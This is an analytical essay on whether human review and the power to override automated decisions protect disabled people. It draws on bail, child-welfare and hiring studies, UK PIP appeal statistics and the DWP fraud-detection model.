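People have praised the standard more than they have used it. Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it, and its *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI* says organisations may adopt it "in whole or in part". An agency could therefore make its website accessible but not offer the choice of a human decision, which is more demanding. No public body appears to have announced that it offers the choice in clause 11.4.3.

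*Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, a note to clients from the American law firm Baker Botts, predicts that buyers will write the standard's requirements into contracts, and it lists the human alternative among the requirements likely to become a baseline in practice. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) recommends the standard to employers as a benchmark. These are lawyers' forecasts and advice, and neither source shows that a disabled person has yet obtained a human decision because of the standard.

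In June, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, with new legislation promised over five years. Jaeger and colleagues, writing from the perspective of autistic and disabled Canadians, say the strategy acknowledges the standard but argue that commitments alone will not deliver inclusive AI. They want the government to apply the standard consistently, fund it, report on progress and assess federally supported AI systems against it.

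They criticize the standard's implementation, not its content. But they propose requiring human oversight wherever AI informs a consequential decision. This would protect people who did not know they had a choice, whereas clause 11.4.3 applies only on request.

Canada has been more willing to make rules on accessible technology binding, and amended regulations take effect in December 2027 and December 2028, according to the Government of Canada's *Direction on Information Communication Technologies Accessibility*. A blind applicant may therefore have an enforceable right to a form that works with her screen reader well before she has an enforceable right to choose a human to assess her answers.

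Accessibility Standards Canada plans further standards on generative AI and on the tools people use to build AI systems, according to its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* (2026). It must begin reviewing the current standard by December 2029. By then there may be figures on how many people choose a human decision, how long they wait for it and whether it differs from the system's.

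## Whether reviewers correct the right decisions

A human decision that differs from the system's may be better or worse. Three quantities determine whether review leaves fewer people with a wrong decision: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong (p), the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output (s), and the chance that a reviewer replaces a right output with a wrong decision, which is a mistaken override (f). Reviewers correct p × s of all decisions and spoil (1 − p) × f of them. Review therefore reduces errors only if

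p × s > (1 − p) × f

Suppose an agency uses an automated system to decide 10,000 cases, and its reviewers correct half of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 5 per cent of the right ones. In this made-up example, review reduces the total number of errors only if the system gets more than about 9 per cent of cases wrong.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
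| Wrong before review | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 250 | 1,500 |
| Right outputs that reviewers spoil | 475 | 350 |
| Wrong after review | 725 | 1,850 |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. They raise the error rate from 5 to 7.25 per cent when the system is fairly accurate, and cut it from 30 to 18.5 per cent when it is less accurate. They leave the error rate unchanged when the system is wrong in one case in 11. Reviewers who added errors in one agency might therefore still reduce them in another with a less accurate system.

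The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. Leaving the woman with multiple sclerosis on 14 hours of care when she needs 25 may be much worse than giving someone else five hours too many. In the first column, review does more good than harm overall if each correction does more than 1.9 times as much good as each mistaken override does harm. That seems plausible if officials can only raise an allocation, as under the Australian override bill. If they can also lower it, a mistaken override may leave another disabled person short of care.

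Reviewers can reduce errors without looking at every case. Suppose people with fluctuating conditions make up 5 per cent of applicants, and the system is wrong for 62 per cent of them but only 2 per cent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 5 per cent. If reviewers look only at people with fluctuating conditions, the error rate in that group falls from 62 to about 33 per cent, and the overall rate falls to about 3.5 per cent.

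An agency can easily count overrides, but the count includes both those that corrected a wrong decision and those that replaced a right one. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the right decision was. Much of the research on overrides therefore concerns decisions that can be checked against later events, such as an arrest or a child's admission to hospital.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool gave each defendant points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override its recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent where it recommended detention, or 18 per cent overall.

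It was difficult to measure whether they were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Similarly, once an official has raised the woman's care allocation to 25 hours, nobody can observe how she would have managed on 14.

Within a given shift, chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so the judges dealt with similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the behavior of those defendants indicated how the ones detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

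On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Random overrides are as likely to change a right output as a wrong one, so they reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

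The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Their experience and political affiliations were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

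Irrelevant events also affected the less successful judges. After they heard a case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The more successful judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

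An agency that wanted to let only its best reviewers override decisions would struggle to identify them. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to rely on. Most disability reviewers would have far fewer cases with a known right answer.

The judges also had little chance to learn anything new from the defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. The study's warning therefore applies more strongly to officials who review a file than to an assessor who visits someone at home and asks about bad days.

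An official who knows about a disability may still use that knowledge badly. In one sample report from the court, a pretrial officer recommended overriding the tool and treating the defendant more harshly, partly because of evidence of mental illness. The more successful judges were more likely to attach conditions such as counselling to a release. An official deciding on services could similarly see a psychiatric condition as a reason to offer more support or to doubt what the applicant says.

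### Trusting a system too much, too little or selectively

Earlier laboratory experiments had also found that people use an algorithm's advice poorly. In 2019 Green and Chen gave some participants an algorithm's recommendations about defendants. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, these participants predicted more accurately than people without the recommendations but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Their use of the advice also affected Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high. Green later used such results to argue against relying on human oversight.

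The best-known explanation is automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced readers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a more encouraging randomised trial, which found that a chatbot could help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions if its own answers were accurate.

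People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system after seeing it go wrong, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with an answer that someone could in principle discover, such as a diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of how people will behave. Working out how much care someone needs today is closer to a diagnosis, so automation bias is probably the greater danger in disability services. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make automation bias worse.

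In a third pattern, selective adherence, people follow a system mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, cite several studies of it, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 study of public sector decisions. An official who thinks people exaggerate their fatigue might accept a figure of 14 hours without question but look for reasons to reduce a figure of 25. That official would have a low s and a high f for people with fatigue, even if the averages for the whole office looked good.

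### Professionals who knew the system might discriminate

Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which players could repay a lender or keep the money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well someone would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

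In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, they followed the generic system as readily as their colleagues followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women, but with the generic system they favoured men. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

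Blind obedience does not explain this, because even when the system clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. These departures did not cancel the system's discrimination. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality had about the same influence whichever system they used, and when they used none, so the system's bias was added to theirs.

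The incentives help explain the result. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the system, whichever version they had. The generic models were also more accurate, at about 92 per cent compared with 85 per cent for the fair ones, although the researchers did not check this on separate data. A professional who corrected the discrimination could therefore expect to lose money. An official whose manager watches the budget has a similar reason not to override the formula when a disabled person needs more hours than it allows.

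Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out.

### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Studies of child protection give more reason for optimism. Two of them concern the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the Pittsburgh system that used disability status to calculate risk. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a worker decides whether the agency should investigate. The tool uses administrative records to give the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an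 investigation.

After the tool's launch in August 2016, the county discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some facts that were in the records, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

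This is useful evidence about software faults, such as the coding errors in Arkansas that put people with cerebral palsy into groups with lower needs. The Pittsburgh workers could detect such errors because they had heard the allegation and could look at the records. The study did not test whether they would notice when a correctly calculated score left out something important. The faulty scores were also often close to the right ones, so following them may have done little harm.

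A second group of researchers compared what the workers did with what the tool would have done by itself. The county later sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the numbers again:

| Share of reported children whom the agency would investigate or did investigate | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
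|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the gap between the two groups was almost the same as before the tool arrived, so the workers mainly kept the tool from widening it. The tool alone would also have led to more investigations of both groups, which may explain part of its larger gap.

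The same reanalysis reversed a comparison of accuracy. With the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which was better. The measure is also doubtful, because it counts a decision as accurate if it matches whether the authorities later placed the child in foster care. An investigation can affect whether that happens, and the workers were trying to do more than predict placement.

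### A randomised trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided some of these problems by running a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a US county and using hospital records to measure harm. Teams of about five workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

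Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports and no more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history. They wrote more about who had custody and what was new or urgent. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

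The trial could not include a group for which the algorithm decided alone, because the legal grounds for an investigation do not always match a high score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the tool did better than the algorithm alone in most versions of this estimate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool helped the workers, but weaker evidence that their decisions were better than the algorithm's would have been.

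It also did not measure overrides as such, since the tool gave a score and no recommendation. But the tool's design is relevant to disability services. The workers knew that the algorithm used only the family's history, not the current report, so they knew what they could contribute. Similarly, an assessor who knows that a form does not cover fluctuating symptoms knows to ask about them. If the agency describes the form as comprehensive, the assessor has less reason to ask.

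### What disagreement costs an official

An official may know that a result is wrong and still let it stand. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the tool can point to its recommendation.

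In care decisions, that protection would mostly favour the lower figure. An official who follows the system and grants 14 hours has an excuse if the woman develops a pressure sore, but one who grants 25 has to defend the extra 11 hours alone.

Public pressure can make reviewers follow an algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges who faced re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

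Officials may also fail to adjust when an agency changes a system. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that recommended whether officers should detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers then disagreed only slightly more often with its recommendations to detain, even though it made many more of them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. For the same reason, a power to override might not protect disabled people if an agency made its care formula less generous.

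The procedure for overriding can also discourage officials. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which a participant from a civil society organisation considered Avola, a system that gives caseworkers recommendations. Officially, the caseworker has the final say, but the participant suggested that caseworkers might feel too rushed to disagree, particularly if they had to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. This was a possible scenario, not a finding about real caseworkers. An extra step does not always prevent corrections. In Pittsburgh, workers departed from faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

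Some managers in the Polish job-seeker system banned overrides. A ban reduces both s and f to zero, so every error the system makes reaches the job seeker. A low override rate also limits how many errors review can correct. If officials override 1 per cent of decisions and the system gets 10 per cent wrong, they correct at most a tenth of its errors.

### What carries over to disability decisions

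The encouraging and discouraging studies seem to differ most in what the reviewer knew. The bail judges mostly worked from a report, whereas the child-welfare workers had fresh information about the family that the tool did not use. A reviewer who reads the woman's completed form is in much the same position as the judges, while one who talks to her about her bad days is closer to the child-welfare workers. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies differ in many other ways.

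The benefit of review depends as much on the automated system's error rate as on the reviewers' skill, and for most disability systems nobody knows that rate. Suppose Idaho's budget tool was wrong in 10 or 15 per cent of cases, as officials there roughly estimated. Reviewers who corrected half of the wrong budgets and wrongly changed 5 per cent of the right ones would have reduced the error rate from 10 to 9.5 per cent, or from 15 to 11.75 per cent. These are small gains for reviewing 3,600 budgets. Reviewing only the budgets likely to be wrong could have achieved most of the benefit with far fewer mistaken overrides.

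But software that selects cases for review has to select the right ones. In one set-up that Yorke tested, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of outputs, although about 30 per cent of the labels differed from the human coders' labels. Even if every flagged label had been wrong, a perfect reviewer could have corrected only about 3 per cent of the errors.

The Commission's experiment is the most relevant evidence on inequitable decisions, and it is discouraging. The professionals were warned that the system took account of gender and nationality, and they could see how much each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade. An official who reviews one care decision has neither the warning nor that information. The Pittsburgh workers did keep a racial gap from widening, but this may not carry over to care assessments, because many officials know that race can distort child-welfare decisions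 and few will have heard that fluctuating symptoms can distort a care assessment.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a correct override. In the model that Pokharel and colleagues use for homelessness services, the standard rule gives scarce housing to the most vulnerable household, and the caseworker departs from it when another household would benefit more. Each of these overrides is a mistake by the rule's standard. An official who reasoned like the caseworker might move care hours from someone with motor neurone disease, who will not recover, to someone who could regain independence after an injury. Whether that override is correct depends on what the law says the hours are for.

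The bail, child-welfare and recruitment researchers mainly compared groups by race, gender, nationality or income, and did not report how well overrides worked for disabled people. Idaho's records are more relevant because all the participants were disabled. But nobody independently established which of the budgets that officials raised had been wrong, so s and f can't be calculated from the records. The Australian aged care assessments from 2024-25 have the same limitation, since they could show how often assessors disagreed with the tool but not who was right.

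An agency could estimate s, the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, by having specialists visit a random sample of applicants on several different days, without telling them what the system or the reviewer had decided. If the system was wrong about 100 people in the sample and reviewers had corrected 50 of those results, s would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the agency would need about 2,000 applicants to find those 100. A condition that affects one applicant in 500 would appear only about four times in that sample, so the agency would have to deliberately recruit more people with rare conditions.

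## Whether disabled people can get a review that takes account of their disability

Where an agency reviews automated decisions only on request, even an excellent reviewer cannot correct a decision that nobody challenges. A disabled person has to learn that a system made the decision, understand the reasons for it, and ask for a review in time and in a format they can use. They also have to supply the facts that the system left out and reach someone who understands the disability and has the authority to change the result.

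Small losses at each of these five steps add up. Suppose 100 people receive wrong decisions, and 80 per cent of those who reach each step get past it. Only 33 of them complete all five. If the reviewers then correct half of the wrong decisions they see, the agency corrects about 16 of the 100. If reviewers corrected every wrong decision they saw, that number would rise to 33. If they still corrected only half, but 95 per cent of people got past each step, 77 cases would reach a reviewer and about 39 would be corrected. Some people cannot get past one of the steps at all. A deaf person who can ask for a review only by telephone may never get one, however well the other steps work.

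Official statistics usually start when someone asks for a review, so they miss everyone who dropped out earlier.

### Finding out and asking

Sometimes the official who handles a case does not know that a computer played a part in it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to pick out requests for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record, the staff who check these requests do not know which ones the model picked. DWP does this to prevent bias, but it also means that the official could not tell an applicant whether the model had picked their request. The department's privacy policy mentions AI only in general terms.

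The second step is to understand the decision. This was difficult in Arkansas and Idaho because neither state gave people proper reasons. Even with a clear explanation, the woman with multiple sclerosis would have to notice for herself that the form had no question about bad days. A blind person who receives a printed letter must first find someone to read it.

People in the UK normally have one month to ask DWP to reconsider a benefit decision. Americans have 60 days to appeal against a refusal of disability insurance, according to Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants. A relapse of multiple sclerosis can last for weeks, so a claimant who has one could lose most of a month to the condition she needs to describe. An agency may accept a late request for a good reason, but then the claimant has to explain the delay as well.

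Deadlines also exclude people with good claims. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps some four million people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability, whatever their income. DWP automatically refuses a claim if the person does not return the form in time. In July 2021 the share of challenges that succeeded rose sharply, mainly because of these refusals, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). In the five years to April 2026, 16 per cent of new claims ended without an assessment because DWP refused them early or the person withdrew or did not attend. Nobody knows how many of these people had a disability that made the form or the appointment difficult. Psychiatric conditions are the main condition in 40 per cent of PIP assessments, and they can make forms, telephone calls and deadlines especially hard.

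A person who asks may still get no answer. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. DWP repeatedly checked her claim for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people with low incomes, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. She asked several times to speak to its welfare team about the effect on her mental health, but staff ignored her and also lost her complaint. She sent it again and took it to the Independent Case Examiner, who upheld it and recommended an apology and £100. Someone in worse health, or less persistent, would probably have given up much sooner.

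Others do not ask because they fear losing the support they have. When DWP reconsiders a PIP decision, it can lower the award as well as raise it. The closest published figures are for DWP's routine reviews of existing awards. Over the past five years, 22 per cent of these reviews reduced or ended the person's support. Among people who reported a change in their circumstances, often because their condition had worsened, 9 per cent lost some or all of their award. These figures do not measure the risk of challenging a decision, but they explain why a person who depends on the money might not challenge one.

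Most people whom DWP refuses PIP do not challenge the decision. From 2021 to 2025, DWP made 3.6 million first decisions on PIP after an assessment and refused about 1.7 million people. It received 710,000 requests to reconsider, so even if all of these came from people it had refused, more than half of those people did not ask. Many may have accepted that they did not qualify, but the figures do not separate them from people who gave up.

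### Supplying the missing facts

An agency can do some of this work itself. In 2019 DWP officials reconsidering PIP decisions began to contact claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence orally or in writing. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. Something else may have contributed, but one would expect a rise if the files had lacked important facts. The share fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and in the quarter to April 2026 it was 26 per cent.

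PIP law already allows for fluctuating conditions, since a difficulty generally counts if it affects someone on more than half of days. An official could telephone the woman with multiple sclerosis and ask how many days a week she needs help to get out of bed, and her answer might change the result within the rules. The official would have no reason to change anything after reading only the assessor's report from a good day.

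A representative may help too. Allsup, which represents claimants, says its clients succeed at the first stage of a US appeal at twice the national rate. But representatives in these cases are usually paid only if they win, so they have a reason to choose people with strong claims.

### Internal review and independent appeal

Officials make most decisions about disability benefits in the UK and the United States, so the results of challenges show how well human review works in this field, whether or not a computer was involved. Both countries have an internal review followed by an independent one. In the UK, a person must ask DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to a tribunal. In the United States, a different examiner reconsiders the claim, and the person can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Social Security Administration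 (SSA), but the law protects their independence.

| Decisions | Changed at internal review | Changed at an independent hearing |
|---|---|---|
| PIP, first decisions, 2021–2025 | 16% | 65% |
| PIP, later reviews of an award, 2021–2025 | 28% | 80% |
| US disability benefits | 16% | 50% |

The PIP figures are from DWP and the American ones from Empire Justice Center, a legal organisation in New York. More recent PIP appeals have had similar results. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), from the Ministry of Justice, reports that claimants won 67 per cent of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing between April and June 2026.

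People who challenge a PIP decision are not typical of those who receive one, as with the Australian aged care reviews, so the figures do not show that 65 per cent of PIP decisions are mistaken. Nor do they show that a tribunal is four times as good as a DWP reviewer, because people who go on to a tribunal after losing once may have stronger cases or more help. Other factors lower the tribunal's rate, since the internal review has already corrected some obvious mistakes and DWP concedes some appeals before the hearing. The tribunal may also know more than the reviewer did. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, people can bring further evidence to a hearing, including what they say in person.

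Counting all the changed decisions avoids some of these problems. Out of every 1,000 first decisions on PIP, about 200 led to a request for reconsideration, and DWP changed the award in about 30 of those cases. About 70 people appealed. DWP changed the decision in favour of about 13 of them before a hearing, and the tribunal found for about 30 more. So more people got a better result after appealing (about 43) than from reconsideration (about 30), which is meant to make an appeal unnecessary. Selection cannot explain this difference, because DWP had already reconsidered the cases of everyone who appealed. New evidence may explain part of it, although an official could have asked for much of that evidence earlier.

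DWP changed its decision before the tribunal hearing in 45 per cent of appeals that followed a review of an existing award. Its own staff could therefore reach a different decision, but often did so only when an independent hearing was approaching. An internal review may work better when someone outside the agency might examine the result.

About half of the people who complete a reconsideration, more than 300,000 over the five years, get no change and do not appeal. If one in five of them would have won an appeal, about another 60,000 people went without money that a tribunal would have given them. Nobody has tested the cases of people who stopped, so the true share could be higher or much lower.

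Challenging a decision also takes a long time. In April 2026 the median reconsideration of a new PIP claim took 43 days. Social security appeals that finished between April and June took an average of 37 weeks. About 129,000 appeals were waiting at the end of June, though the Ministry of Justice thinks it may have overcounted by about 5,000. Tribunals received 46,000 new appeals that quarter. They dealt with 31,000, and at that rate they would need about a year to clear the queue even if no new appeals arrived.

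DWP can pay arrears of PIP to someone who wins, but nobody can make up missed hours of care afterwards. If the woman with multiple sclerosis faced the same waits for both stages, she would miss about 470 hours of help before a tribunal raised her allocation from 14 hours to 25.

The American internal review stage adds eight months on average, according to a fact sheet from claimants' representatives cited by Empire Justice Center, and 84 per cent of people are still refused at the end of it. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would let people skip it and go straight to a hearing. SSA tested removing the stage altogether in ten states from 1999 to 2020. Making it optional seems better for disabled people, because someone with an obvious error to correct could still use it, but more people would join the queue for a hearing.

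### What reviewers lack

Reviewers need time to find out what a file omits. A union report covered by Disability News Service in November 2026 found that DWP had too few staff, and that claimants faced inappropriate penalties and poor support as a result. The union has an interest in arguing for more staff, but DWP's own figures also suggest that staffing matters. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* links faster reconsiderations since October 2025 to an increase in decision-makers. The median wait for new claims then fell by 36 days in the quarter to April 2026. As officials sped up, they also changed a larger share of the first decisions that people asked them to reconsider, rising from 11 per cent of those made in late 2024 to 16 per cent of those made in late 2025.

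Expertise in the person's disability is harder to supply. DWP records 536 disabling conditions among PIP claimants, and no reviewer can know them all. DWP decision-makers are generally not clinicians, and they rely on a report by a health professional who may have met the person once. A PIP tribunal usually includes a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. This may be one reason claimants do so much better there, but the statistics do not show how much is due to the panel's expertise rather than its independence or the chance to speak to it.

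A short agency briefing could teach a reviewer that multiple sclerosis fluctuates, which is all she needs to know to ask about bad days. The Canadian standard's clause on human decision-makers goes further and calls for someone who knows disabled people's needs in the field concerned. For a rare condition, the applicant or their own doctor may be the only expert available, so the reviewer has to be willing to learn from them.

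The reviewer starts from the assessor's report, even if it is poor. DWP has used auditors to check the quality of these reports, but Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reports that the auditors were on secondment from the private companies that employ the assessors. An auditor who expects to return to a company has a reason to judge its reports leniently.

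Reviewers also lack data about other people's cases. Neither an official who reads the woman's file nor her legal representative can see whether people with fluctuating conditions generally get too few hours. The agency could give reviewers regular figures on how each group fares, but only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

### The UK's benefit-fraud systems

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is an example of the problem with group data. People who make a new claim can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP introduced the model in 2021, and it was trained on past fraud cases. It scores each request and, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains, flags those above a threshold for staff to check. DWP adds a random sample of requests that the model scores as low-risk. An official then looks at the available information and approves or refuses the advance,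 a human decision that DWP calls "the ultimate safeguard".

Hiding the score is a sensible precaution, since bail judges and radiologists often deferred to computer advice that they could see. Mixing in low-risk requests also makes it harder for staff to assume that everyone they check is dishonest. The delay for legitimate applicants is usually short, with a median of one day when staff approve a flagged request. But the record lists no required training for using the model and no separate way to challenge a referral. A person can contest only the official's decision about the payment.

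Outsiders cannot tell how often officials disagree with the model. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Calculating the rate of disagreement would also require the number of flagged requests that staff approved, but DWP withholds information about the scale of the model's use.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the answer, which gave no figures for any group and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the advances model if a request for an advance is not a "claim" and a check by staff is not an "investigation", but a claimant who read the answer could easily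 conclude that no AI was involved.

In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People threatened legal action over DWP's fraud algorithms, after disabled people reported stressful checks. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained an internal analysis of the advances model. The analysis found "statistically significant" disparities related to disability and other characteristics. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says the system discriminates against disabled people. A committee of MPs concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analyses.

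DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged people who had reported an illness 0.37 times as often as people who had not. Among those flagged, staff refused advances to people who had reported an illness 0.55 times as often as to the others. DWP called this a good outcome because both rates were lower for people with an illness.

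The real numbers of flagged requests are not public. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants in each group, and the model flags 100 of those without an illness, of whom staff refuse 60. At DWP's ratios, the model would flag 37 of those with an illness, and staff would refuse about 12. About 25 people with an illness would face an unfounded check, compared with 40 of the others. But two-thirds of the checks on people with an illness would be unfounded, compared with two-fifths for everyone else. At these ratios, the model flags people who report an illness less often, but its flags are less reliable for them.

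The assessment also depends on the human safeguard working. DWP counts a flag as correct if an official refused the advance. Suppose the model flags a man with a brain injury, and an official refuses him because he cannot find a document the official asked for. The analysis would record that the model had correctly identified fraud. If staff often misjudge disabled people in this way, the model will look more accurate than it is.

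DWP did not measure disability itself either. Universal Credit applicants can answer optional equality questions, but fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model flagged had given a usable answer, which was too few under DWP's rules. The question about illness covers "disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions", and DWP warns against treating the answers as a measure of disability in the legal sense. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's account of internal documents, treats reported illness as a proxy for disability and says that analyses of pilot tools also found disparities related to it. DWP is right that people who report an illness are not the same group as people who are legally disabled, but without better data, neither DWP nor its critics can show whether the model is fair to disabled people. Even good figures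 for disabled people as a whole could hide a problem for people with a particular condition.

An outside body can sometimes press the department further than a claimant can. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, took up concerns that the model discriminated by nationality, but its work did not cover disability. It asked DWP for assurances and closed the matter without further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the MPs' committee, who wants departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

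DWP is now also testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims staff should check. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the tool could disadvantage some claimants. The department calls these checks "targeted case reviews", but claimants do not request them.

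A human decision at the end of such a check does not undo the harm of being selected for it. There is no indication that AI selected Jane, the woman in Bristol, but her case shows how selection can harm a disabled person. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between checks. It started a new check on Jane less than three months after the last had ended, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. That check finished in May, and another began in November. The checks were damaging her health, as her doctor had warned, whatever officials decided about her payments. Jane needed someone with the authority to stop them. DWP did not tell her that the checks would stop until the day the examiner upheld her complaint, more than two years after the first of them began.

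## What the wording of an override requirement has to settle

A law could give officials the power to override an automated decision and still leave the woman with multiple sclerosis on 14 hours of care. Whether the power helps her depends on details that a short clause leaves open, such as who holds it, when they must consider using it and what happens to her in the meantime.

### Which decisions, and whose power

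"A human shall be able to override" could mean that the software must accept a different figure, or that someone must have the legal power to enter one. In Australian aged care, the override button stayed in the software after assessors lost the power to use it for ongoing home support. To create a legal power, a clause has to let an official depart from the automated result even where another law fixes that result, and give the new decision the same legal effect as the one it replaces.

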